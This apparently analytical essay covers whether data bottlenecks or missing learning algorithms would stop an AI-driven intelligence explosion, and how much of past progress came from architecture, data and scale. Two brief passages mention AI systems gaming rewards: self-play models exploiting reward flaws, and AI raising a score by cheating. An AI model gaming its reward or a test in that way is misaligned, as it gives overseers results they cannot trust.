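He also gives a reason to think the effect is small. In many areas, developers have been approaching the ceiling for years, and software progress there may not have slowed. If the difficulty rises gradually as data nears the ceiling, the historical trend already reflects most of the added difficulty, and progress could even speed up once developers pass the ceiling. But he leans toward a sharper change at the ceiling, because extracting existing knowledge and creating new knowledge seem to him like different activities. No measurement yet settles which view is right.

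### The paradigm tax

Davidson's other bottleneck arises because AI that matches human researchers would still need far more data than people do to learn a new idea. Its skill would depend on having trained on an enormous amount of relevant text. Today's models understand the transformer because they trained on millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, not because they read the paper that introduced it.

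If the AI workforce then invents something as important as the transformer, or a better programming language, it will have no tutorials to learn from, and human-made environments may teach it outdated ways of working. An AI workforce that matched people on the old techniques could do worse than them on the new ones. Davidson calls this loss of ability the paradigm tax.

AI could write the missing tutorials and programs itself. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic pretraining data, used a model to rephrase good web documents in different styles, and the resulting data clearly outperformed other public synthetic datasets. But the study also found that good synthetic data is hard to make, harder still to make useful for larger models, and potentially very expensive. If an AI invented a technique, there would be no human documents about it to rephrase, so the AI would first have to work out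 correct and varied uses of the technique, presumably by running experiments.

Companies could also train models that need fewer examples or can learn more from material in their input. They could avoid techniques that are too costly to teach, but they would then lose the benefits of those techniques. Davidson notes that no person has ten years' experience with a brand-new method either, and that AI has an advantage because thousands of copies of a model could practice it at once. He also cautions that the tax does not necessarily mean progress will fall below today's pace. He argues that a shortage of good web text made progress in 2025 slower than it might have been, but new techniques such as RL kept the overall pace up.

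He is not worried about the quantity of data. He defines software progress as getting the same performance from less computing power and data, and researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments.

### When a slowdown would stop the acceleration

Davidson expects both bottlenecks to slow each step of progress, but he still expects each step to be shorter than the last. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step took 50% longer, they would take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still be much shorter than the first.

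The argument is easy to write down. Let the first step take *b* months without any data problem, let each later step take a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, and let *h* be the factor by which data problems lengthen a step. Step *n* then takes

$$T_n = h_n\, b\, r^{\,n-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = r \cdot \frac{h_{n+1}}{h_n}$$

If *h* is the same at every step, it cancels out of the ratio between successive step times, and each step is shorter than the last whenever *r* is below 1. If *h* grows, progress accelerates only while *h* grows by a factor of less than 1/*r* per step. The table uses invented times in months, with a first step of eight months and *r* = 0.5. In every row with a handicap, the handicap starts at 50%, or *h* = 1.5.

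| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Stays at 1.5 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| *h* multiplies by 1.5 each step | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 32.8 |
| *h* doubles each step | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| *h* triples each step | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 97.5 |

Davidson's conclusion follows if the handicap *h* stays constant, and it still holds if *h* grows somewhat. If *h* doubles at each step, progress no longer accelerates, and if it triples, progress slows down. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. Multiplying *h* by 1.5 at each step would already make it take longer than that, although each step would still be shorter than the last.

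How much *h* must grow to cancel the acceleration depends on how strong the acceleration is. If each step would otherwise take 90% as long as the one before, growth in *h* of about 11% per step is enough. Davidson says the acceleration might be weak because some algorithmic improvements work better in larger training runs, and the explosion would have to proceed without much more computing power. He says this could plausibly prevent an explosion altogether, but he counts it as a shortage of computing power, not data.

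He argues that the handicap is constant because superior human data is missing at every step above the ceiling, so its absence can't make later steps harder than earlier ones. He makes a similar argument about the paradigm tax, since no new paradigm comes with a library of human writing. Elsewhere he describes that tax as a one-time burden on companies, after which their models can learn new concepts easily. In that case the handicap would shrink, which would favor acceleration even more. But the handicap could also grow for reasons other than the loss of human data, such as if the quality of AI-made data becomes harder to check at each step.

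### Models that train on their own problems

Experiments with self-play give some idea of how this could happen. In self-play, a model writes its own problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes systems that improve this way without human-written tasks. It also reports that training tends to collapse unless something filters the tasks and ties the rewards to reality.

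In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one such system, R-Zero, for 15 rounds on a small model with four billion weights. A questioner writes mathematics problems and a solver answers each one several times. R-Zero has no answer key for these problems, so the solver's most common answer counts as correct. The questioner earns the highest reward when half of the solver's answers agree, a sign that the problem is neither too easy nor too hard. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked at round 4, levelled off, and fell from round 9 onward.

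To find out why, they measured how much new material each round contained. They trained a small language model on the previous round's problems and answers, then checked how much worse it predicted the current round's. The difference reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. From then on, the model under study was mostly practicing things it could already do. Other researchers attribute such declines to models exploiting flaws in the reward, to a loss of variety, or to a model becoming no better at judging answers than at producing them.

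Training on AI-generated tasks can fail even when the answers can be checked reliably. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies a coding task in which one part of the system writes short Python programs and another predicts what they print, and running the program gives the true answer. When the researchers removed the filter that decided which generated tasks entered training, the system collapsed and did not recover, whatever reward they used. The same happened in a tiny artificial language they built to rule out peculiarities of Python as the cause.

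In R-Zero, the AI-made data soon added little that was new, and accuracy eventually fell with further training on it. If data for AI research lost its value in the same way, the handicap would grow. But the comparison is loose, because R-Zero had no outside check on its answers, whereas an automated researcher could train a network and measure the result. A company would also filter its tasks, change its methods and bring in new data when progress stalled. The handicap seems most likely to grow where experiments are too expensive to run often, because a model's judgement about large training runs would then depend more on its own untested answers and less on measurements.

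### Before the explosion

Davidson's defense of acceleration starts at AI-human parity, so it doesn't show that AI will reach parity soon. He says he has studied the period before parity less and concedes that data bottlenecks "might significantly delay automating AI R&D". The length of the delay depends on how well RL generalizes as companies scale it up and, if it generalizes badly, on how hard it is to collect data specialized to AI research. He thinks limits on the quantity and quality of text are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. Reed's claim about AI research is therefore compatible with most of Davidson's essay, despite its title, *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*.

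Davidson generally expects no major data bottlenecks in the explosion itself beyond the ceiling and the tax, because AI companies do AI research themselves. When a model fails at part of that research, they can watch the failure where the work happens, and AIs and human experts can write demonstrations, tests and environments to correct it. Companies have the same access before parity, but at that stage they depend more on the human experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for several leading laboratories, told Transformer that the supply of such experts is a serious limit.

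Some parts of the research process may still have very little data when AI reaches parity. Davidson expects people to keep doing those parts. He thinks that if no people were available, the AIs would get by with constant checking and very long reasoning, and make up the lost time elsewhere. That would be enough for parity, but a superhuman AI researcher would have to match the best people even at those parts.

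## The view that a new learning algorithm is needed

Some prominent researchers think better data won't be enough because the problem is how today's models learn. They disagree about what is missing, but between them they claim four defects: models learn nothing lasting once they are in use, need far too many examples, depend on people for those examples, and lack a proper model of the world. Some of these defects might prevent AI from replacing office workers in general without preventing it from doing AI research.

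### What the critics want instead

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long held that language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts what would follow from a possible action given the current state of the world, so that the system can compare plans before acting. LeCun wants such models to learn largely from video and other sensory data, and to predict abstract features of a scene instead of every pixel.

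Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, objects to training AI by imitation. A language model learns to predict what a person would say next, whereas an animal learns by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. Sutton thinks intelligence comes from learning from experience in pursuit of a goal, and that this learning should never stop.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and said that a student who also did well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career. He guessed that a system able to learn like a person was five to 20 years away.

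Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, listed abilities that models lacked in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still a decade away* (2025). For example, they couldn't remember what a user had told them the week before or operate a computer reliably. He also called RL terrible, though better than the alternatives. When an attempt succeeds, the usual method makes every step in it more likely, including the mistaken ones.

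Karpathy has since changed his mind about part of this. He had spent months tuning his setup for training a small GPT-2-type model. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he then let an AI agent work on it for one night, and the agent found adjustments he had missed. He now thinks researchers should remove themselves from the process wherever success can be measured with a number. He still doubts that the gains will carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

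Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI safety researcher who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, studies how the brain learns and expects a future kind of AI to learn in a similar way. *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, his 2026 conversation with Liron Shapira, still treats "brain-like AGI" as the next generation of AI and describes RL on checkable tasks as a "thin layer" of real intelligence in today's models.

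### Learning that lasts

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a model with frozen weights to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones. Continual learning, also called online learning, would fix this, but it is hard because training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned earlier.

Patel has treated the problem as a major obstacle since June 2025. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a line of students who have never touched a saxophone. Each tries to play, writes notes for the next student and leaves. No matter how good the notes get, no student will play well on the first try, because the skill has to build up in one person's brain. Patel thinks that many workplace skills are like this, and that an AI that only passes notes from session to session therefore can't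 do a whole job as well as a person.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* that an AI scientist with fixed weights has no reliable way to keep forming hunches from new results, as human scientists do. He pasted an unpublished essay of his into ChatGPT, which identified him after nine paragraphs but couldn't name a feature that gave him away. Lee concludes that models have a great deal of knowledge they can't put into words, and that they acquire it only in training. He thinks a remedy may require rethinking the transformer.

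His argument applies directly to AI research, since research taste consists largely of hunches. But an AI company can retrain the model that does its research. In a comment that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested fine-tuning the model every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from its own work. He called this a "janky" solution that would later be replaced by something more elegant.

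Retraining also makes financial sense for a laboratory. A processor works efficiently only when it uses the same weights to answer many requests at once. Patel roughly calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400. A single user with a personal set of weights might pay over 100 times as much for each answer. A laboratory running thousands of copies of one automated researcher could give them all the same updated weights and avoid that extra cost.

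Leading laboratories also reply that a model might not need to change its weights if it could hold six months of work in its input, since new employees often take six months to become useful. Patel sets out this argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Lee points out, though, that the input limit for leading models had stayed at around a million tokens for a couple of years.

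Developers can work around the limit with notes and with compaction, in which a model summarizes its session when the input fills up and continues from the summary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that such methods will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. In one example it gives, the saved notes included an irrelevant remark about an apple. Claude ignored the remark, but Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, always brought it up. Using saved notes well includes ignoring the irrelevant ones, which newer models do better.

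An agent can also store a skill as a program. Zvi responds to the saxophone story by saying that, with enough work and the right equipment, he could write software to make a robot play the instrument almost perfectly. Although this would be a strange way to learn music, writing software to do a task is normal in AI research. An agent that works out how to diagnose a failed training run can save the method as a script for later use.

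The lack of continual learning therefore seems a bigger obstacle for a general worker, who must learn one employer's habits from occasional feedback, than for an AI researcher. The main exception is the hunches Lee describes. Weekly retraining could supply those too, but only if a week of experiments gives the model enough examples to learn from.

In August 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence bearing on the problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts his remark with the more pessimistic view that Patel and Sutskever share. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for updating weights during use may be closer than people assume, which would shorten the path to human-level AI if those methods scale and no other major obstacle appears.

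### Learning from few examples

Models train on hundreds of thousands of times more words than a person encounters while growing up, and Patel argues that making models larger won't close the gap. Davidson thinks this need for so much data is probably connected to the poor generalization that worries Sutskever, because both make a model perform poorly wherever it has little data.

The laboratories respond that how quickly a finished model learns within a session matters more than how efficiently it was trained, because training happens only once. Davidson agrees that models already learn far more efficiently from their input than from training, although this kind of learning still has big weaknesses.

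Ryan Greenblatt, whom Zvi also quotes, doubts that AI and humans learn in fundamentally different ways. He suspects that people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. RL could do the same, using a colleague's feedback or the model's own judgement of the result. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do, and they learn less from each adjustment. Greenblatt calls both weaknesses matters of degree and says both are improving. He added in 2025 that on most useful tasks, models ran into other problems before these weaknesses mattered. When software engineers had three hours for a job, agents did worse than the engineers because the agents got confused, and remembering more from previous jobs wouldn't have helped much.

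In AI research, this defect matters most where examples are expensive. A lab can run thousands of small experiments and train a model on all of them, even if the model learns little from each, but it can't afford thousands of full-size training runs. A general worker meets rare situations more often than an AI researcher does, because customers and offices differ.

### Learning without human examples

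Sutton's objection fits pretraining well, since the model simply learns to continue human text. It fits RL less well, because the model then makes its own attempts and learns from the results. But RL can reinforce only what the model already does occasionally. If one rollout succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent rollouts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 64 rollouts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 47% chance of producing at least one success to learn from, while a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.6% chance. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives this as the reason laboratories need so many expert demonstrations, which raise the model's success rate until it can learn from its own attempts.

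Human examples thus determine where RL can start, but they needn't limit what a model eventually learns through it. AI systems have now proved mathematical results that no person had proved, so they can't have copied those proofs from anyone. This is good evidence that, at least in fields with checkable answers, a system trained on human text can do more than repeat what people know.

Even a reliable way to check results isn't enough by itself for models to improve quickly. Patel wonders why they have improved slowly at using ordinary websites and office programs, when it's easy to check whether an online order went through. One reason he gives is that the work isn't "grindable": a laboratory can't send a thousand agents through checkout on Amazon's real website because Amazon would block them, so it has to build a copy of the site first. In coding, the laboratory can duplicate the workspace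 a thousand times at almost no cost.

Small machine-learning experiments are grindable in this sense, but the direction of a research program isn't, because a laboratory can't repeat the same two years with a thousand different plans. Dependence on human examples is therefore a serious problem for research taste and a mild one for running experiments.

### A model of the world

LeCun's criticism is strongest when an AI must act in the physical world. A robot that can't predict how a cup will tip needs a great many demonstrations of pouring. An AI researcher works with code, logs and processors, so it needs almost no knowledge of how physical objects behave.

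An AI that does AI research needs to predict how a change to the training recipe will affect the finished model. If it could do this well before running the experiment, it would have a world model in LeCun's sense, though only of neural networks. Nobody has shown that a transformer can't learn such a model from records of experiments. If LeCun is right about the physical world, capable robots and the automation of many manual jobs will have to wait for a new learning algorithm, but AI research might not.

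### Could AI researchers invent what they lack?

Even if the critics are right about all four defects, an AI with all four might still discover the algorithm that removes them, which is the plan Davidson defends. Patel ended his June 2026 essay by putting off the question of whether systems that learn so inefficiently could do this.

The plan is coherent, but it would fail if finding a human-like learning algorithm required abilities that only human-like learners have. Evolution produced the human brain without any such abilities, so they can't be strictly necessary. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, and a company would need a much faster search.

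In Forethought's essay, Davidson describes four routes the search could take, starting from AI that already matches a company's human researchers:

- The automated researchers could improve ordinary training so that it needs fewer examples. The brain proves that greater efficiency is possible, but Davidson isn't sure this route will reach it, since nobody knows how much the efficiency of training has improved so far.
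- They could make learning within a session much stronger. He thinks this requires "neuralese", in which a model stores its thoughts as internal numerical states instead of words, and so can build up new concepts as it works.
- They could make a small amount of real data go further by having AI generate practice material from it, or from detailed simulations of a workplace.
- If deep learning as a whole hits a limit, they could search for a replacement along many lines at once.

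Davidson expects some combination to work, partly because companies would have strong reasons to pursue it. His list shows that a company wouldn't have to reproduce the brain's algorithm, and could use any method that let a model learn a job from no more data than a person needs. The list doesn't show that AI would be good at finding such a method. He relies for that on the assumption that AI has already matched human researchers as a workforce, but human researchers haven't found one yet.

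Reed thinks models become good at what they practice, so he doubts that even a very good automated researcher would invent new paradigms. The history of AI has far too few major changes of method to train on, and a laboratory can't easily build an environment that rewards a model for inventing another.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reaches a similar conclusion from his knowledge of model training. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he agrees that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of processors. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would become more valuable as the engineering became easier. His forecast is still compatible with the missing algorithm arriving quickly, because a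 person could have the idea and thousands of AI engineers could test it.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that if a human-like learner were really close, the effort to train models on checkable tasks would be doomed, since such a learner would pick up those skills by itself. He reversed his position in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, holds that training on checkable tasks is how laboratories get to the human-like learner. He now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and superintelligence by 2030.

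Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. He recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics, but replies that AI solved the prize problem without that ability.

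Patel then argues that the missing ability matters less in AI research. Mathematicians care about many individual problems only because they might lead to new concepts, whereas AI companies want a training recipe that works, whether or not anyone understands why. He thinks most advances in deep learning needed little new theory, and he gives the transformer as an example. Before 2017, many researchers knew that attention could carry information across long texts and make training easier to run in parallel. Sholto Douglas has told him that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that could work without rest and draw on all the relevant papers might have combined these ideas sooner.

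The example is a good reply to Reed because it suggests that a new paradigm can be a combination of old parts. But hindsight makes the right combination look easier to find than it was, since an AI in 2015 would have faced thousands of plausible ones. The transformer's advantage also showed up quickly on an existing test, translation. A very different learning algorithm might do worse than a well-tuned transformer until researchers had worked on it for years. Neural networks did worse than rival methods on many standard tests for much of the 1990s and 2000s, so a system that kept only what raised its score would have dropped them.

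Cindy Wu raised the related objection that before an AI can improve a score, someone has to define one that the AI can't raise by cheating. She considers this most of the work of building general intelligence. In his follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers by suggesting measures that would apply to any kind of learner, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or how quickly an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

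These tests measure learning itself, so they are well suited to finding a better algorithm. The video-game test looks practical, since developers can keep making new games and software can score them. The relativity test would be much harder to run. Little text survives from before 1700 compared with what current models are trained on, so today's methods would produce a very weak model. That is a problem because a search needs a test on which slightly better algorithms earn slightly better scores. Wu's objection therefore still applies to the most ambitious tests, but not to every test.

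So someone who thinks a new learning algorithm is necessary can still expect one soon. Transformer reports that both camps broadly agree that human-level AI requires new discoveries, but one camp expects them to come quickly once AI does the research, while the other expects them to take five years, 20 years or longer. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gives a probability of over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, gives a probability of about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

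## How much past progress came from architecture and scale

Both sides of the dispute over architecture appeal to history, so it matters how much past progress came from the transformer. Researchers compare the transformer with other improvements by expressing each as an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

### Improvements measured in compute

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If a laboratory needs 8 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain loss with its old training recipe and 2 × 10²⁰ with a new one, the gain is four. Using the new recipe with the old compute budget should produce a model as good as the old recipe would have produced with four times that budget.

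That last step assumes the gain is the same at both sizes. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their gain changes with the amount of compute. A new kind of layer might save nothing in a small model and 90% of the compute in a large one. Its gain would rise from 1x to 10x as the laboratory's budget grew, without any further invention.

### Inferring progress from old models

Later work usually starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They analyzed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each one they knew the size, the amount of training text, the publication date and the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a standard piece of text. They began with a known scaling law:

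$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the other letters are constants.

Ho and colleagues then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, as if each weight and token counted for more in later years. They estimated the growth rates that best fitted the 231 models. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the two growth rates together determine how fast the compute needed for a given loss falls.

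"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. At that pace, efficiency would have grown about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the compute laboratories actually used grew about a million-fold. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and the researchers never observed a gain that large in their data. They also warned that recent techniques might bring little benefit in very small models.

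This "algorithmic progress" includes gains from better data, because the fit attributes to the date any improvement that model size and token count don't explain. Suppose two groups train the same network on ten billion tokens, one in 2016 with raw web pages and the other in 2022 with carefully filtered ones. If the 2022 model has the lower loss, the fit records an algorithmic gain, although nobody changed the algorithm. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better data from better use of data.

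It is unclear how much this affects their estimate. In the discussion under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that better training data helps only slightly with predicting a fixed piece of text. It probably helps much more on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, so studies that rely on benchmarks are likely to count more of the gains from better data as algorithmic progress.

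The 2024 study also divided the improvement in performance between scale and algorithmic efficiency. Because each factor's effect depends on the others, the researchers averaged its contribution over the different orders in which the factors could be added. By this measure, 60–95% of the improvement came from scale and the other 5–40% from algorithms. According to Epoch AI's summary, scale includes extra training data as well as extra compute. For the step from a 2012 recurrent network, a relative of the LSTM, to GPT-3, 49% of the improvement came from more weights, 32% from more data (counted in tokens, regardless of quality) and 19% from greater efficiency.

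### Faster estimates and a basic objection

Later studies used benchmarks and arrived at faster but very uncertain rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to measure how the score rises with compute when algorithms and data stay the same. Each increase of one in the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 points. At constant compute, the score of leading models rose by 0.297 points a year, so the yearly compute-equivalent gain was

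$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The answer depends heavily on the first number. Using only Llama 2 gives a yearly gain of about 4, while using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20. The researchers also assumed that gains don't depend on scale, because they had too little data to test this.

Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026 and found estimates of efficiency gains ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Comparing only a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year. Ho's own guess, which includes the later stages of training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

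Even he finds a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency hard to reconcile with how similar the models look. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet both are transformers, and the differences between them seem far too small to explain such a gain.

Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) raised a more basic objection to the 2024 study, whose equation treats all laboratories in a given year as having equally good algorithms. In reality, some laboratories have better algorithms than others, and laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If the laboratories with the best algorithms can beat their rivals with less data, and so use less, models with small datasets would do surprisingly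 well. Data would then look less useful than it is, and the fit would attribute too much of the overall improvement to the passage of time, overestimating algorithmic progress. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the study would instead underestimate algorithmic progress.

Whitfill gauged the size of the error using β, the exponent that determines how quickly the loss falls as data grows. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 study. Because the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If that applied to the whole estimate, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass, because the two values could differ for many other reasons, but Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating. As one remedy,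 Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers assign the algorithm and the compute themselves.

### Rebuilding old models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, ran experiments of this kind for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They have revised the paper's figures since the first version in November 2025. Ho's review cites a total gain of over 20,000-fold at 10²³ operations, whereas the current version gives 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²².

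The team started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million weights, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The modern method of encoding each token's position in the text was 44% more efficient than the 2017 method. Rescaling the network's internal signals before each attention layer instead of after it improved efficiency by 87%, and using the AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent improved it by 67%. A newer activation function improved it by 17%, and the learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%.

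Testing old components one at a time exaggerates the value of the new ones. For four of the changes since 2017, multiplying the separate gains predicts a combined gain of 3.55 times, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it.

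Together, the tested changes, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Other papers suggest further factors of about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying all four factors gives about 76, and the 22,000-fold estimate is 290 times larger.

### Gains that grow with scale

Improvements that help large models more than small ones could supply the missing factor. To look for them, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. In both cases the loss followed a curve of the form

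$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is compute and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. With those exponents, every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. Within the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9 to 29 as the target loss became harder to reach. At the compute levels of 2017, the curves put it at about 77.

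A transformer built with 2017 components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer. The changes made since 2017 therefore seem to save about the same fraction of compute at any size.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach's team calculated the loss each rule would give under Chinchilla's scaling law and found similar results at the sizes Kaplan studied, but a growing advantage for Chinchilla's rule at larger sizes. This improvement counts as algorithmic even though it consisted of training smaller models on more text.

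The team then extended the curves to the compute levels of 2023. Because gains multiply, their logarithms add up, which makes it possible to give each change a share of the total:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, under Kaplan's rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Changes that don't depend on scale, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
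| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla rule together make up 88% of the total, which is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5. Better data and tokenizers could fill most of that gap, since estimates from other papers multiply to about five, but Gundlach and colleagues consider those estimates too uncertain to include. Untested improvements or errors in the exponents might also explain the gap. The two totals also cover different periods, since Gundlach's starts in 2012 and Ho's in 2014. If Whitfill is right, the 22,000 may be wrong, so reproducing it exactly wouldn't prove much.

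### Fast progress or none, from the same models

When efficiency gains depend on scale, different measured rates of progress can all be correct, depending on the older design chosen for comparison. Suppose a company adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and then changes only its compute, which grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend for notable models. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM improves by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. But if the comparison is with a dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, the efficiency gain stays at twofold, so the rate of progress is zero.

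Byrnes concludes that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of this kind. One reader of his essay replied that the data includes many models from after 2018 with different dates and sizes, so the fit can in principle distinguish newer models from larger ones. Ho and colleagues tested equations in which the exponents changed over time, which fitted almost as well as the equation they chose. In practice, newer models were usually also larger, so the data can't settle the question.

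Measured against the LSTM, the switch to the transformer outweighs every other algorithmic improvement. But the transformer was already available in 2017, so that switch can't explain why later transformers were better than earlier ones. The dense transformer is a fairer baseline for that question, and changes to its design up to 2023 were worth only a factor of two or three. This supports the claim that most of the recent improvement came from something other than architecture, although it doesn't show how much came from data and how much from compute.

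### How far to trust the extrapolation

Gundlach's transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figures require extending the curves across five orders of magnitude, which makes small errors in the exponents matter a great deal. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations kept fixed, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule would still account for most of the gain.

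The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but few have studied how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did with optimizers. Researchers long thought plain gradient descent was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, until a recent study found settings that made the difference very small.

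The team ran no experiments on data, partly because a model's losses on two different datasets aren't comparable. Patel and Han later ran a data experiment, in September 2026. The transformer's 72% is therefore its share of the gains in this reconstruction, not of everything that made models better. It also leaves out the reasoning models and large-scale RL that came after 2023.

### An inventory and a race

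Byrnes reaches similar conclusions by listing the known improvements. He has never trained a language model and relies on Gundlach's experiments for much of his list, so his estimate isn't independent confirmation. He credits the transformer with a huge gain, and thinks all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 combine to a gain of less than about tenfold, or 30% a year. He raised this from an earlier guess of three- to fivefold after readers pointed to newer techniques the experiments didn't cover, including the Muon optimizer, which one reader credited with about a twofold gain.

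Byrnes's tenfold estimate excludes RL and better data, which he lists separately. It also excludes the changes that made long inputs practical, which he considers very important but can't quantify. He expects a smaller gain from engineering that keeps processors busy, since no processor can be busy more than 100% of the time. According to one reader's figures, large training runs achieved 30% of their processors' peak speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in 2024, an improvement of less than twofold.

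In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed a much higher figure for algorithmic progress, about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more processors, and the extra communication between them slows them from 60% of peak speed to 40%. Its engineers then restore them to 60%. If the company counts the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new processors as extra compute, it has counted the same improvement twice. However, Amodei knows far more than Byrnes about how Anthropic trains its models, and his figure may include gains from better data.

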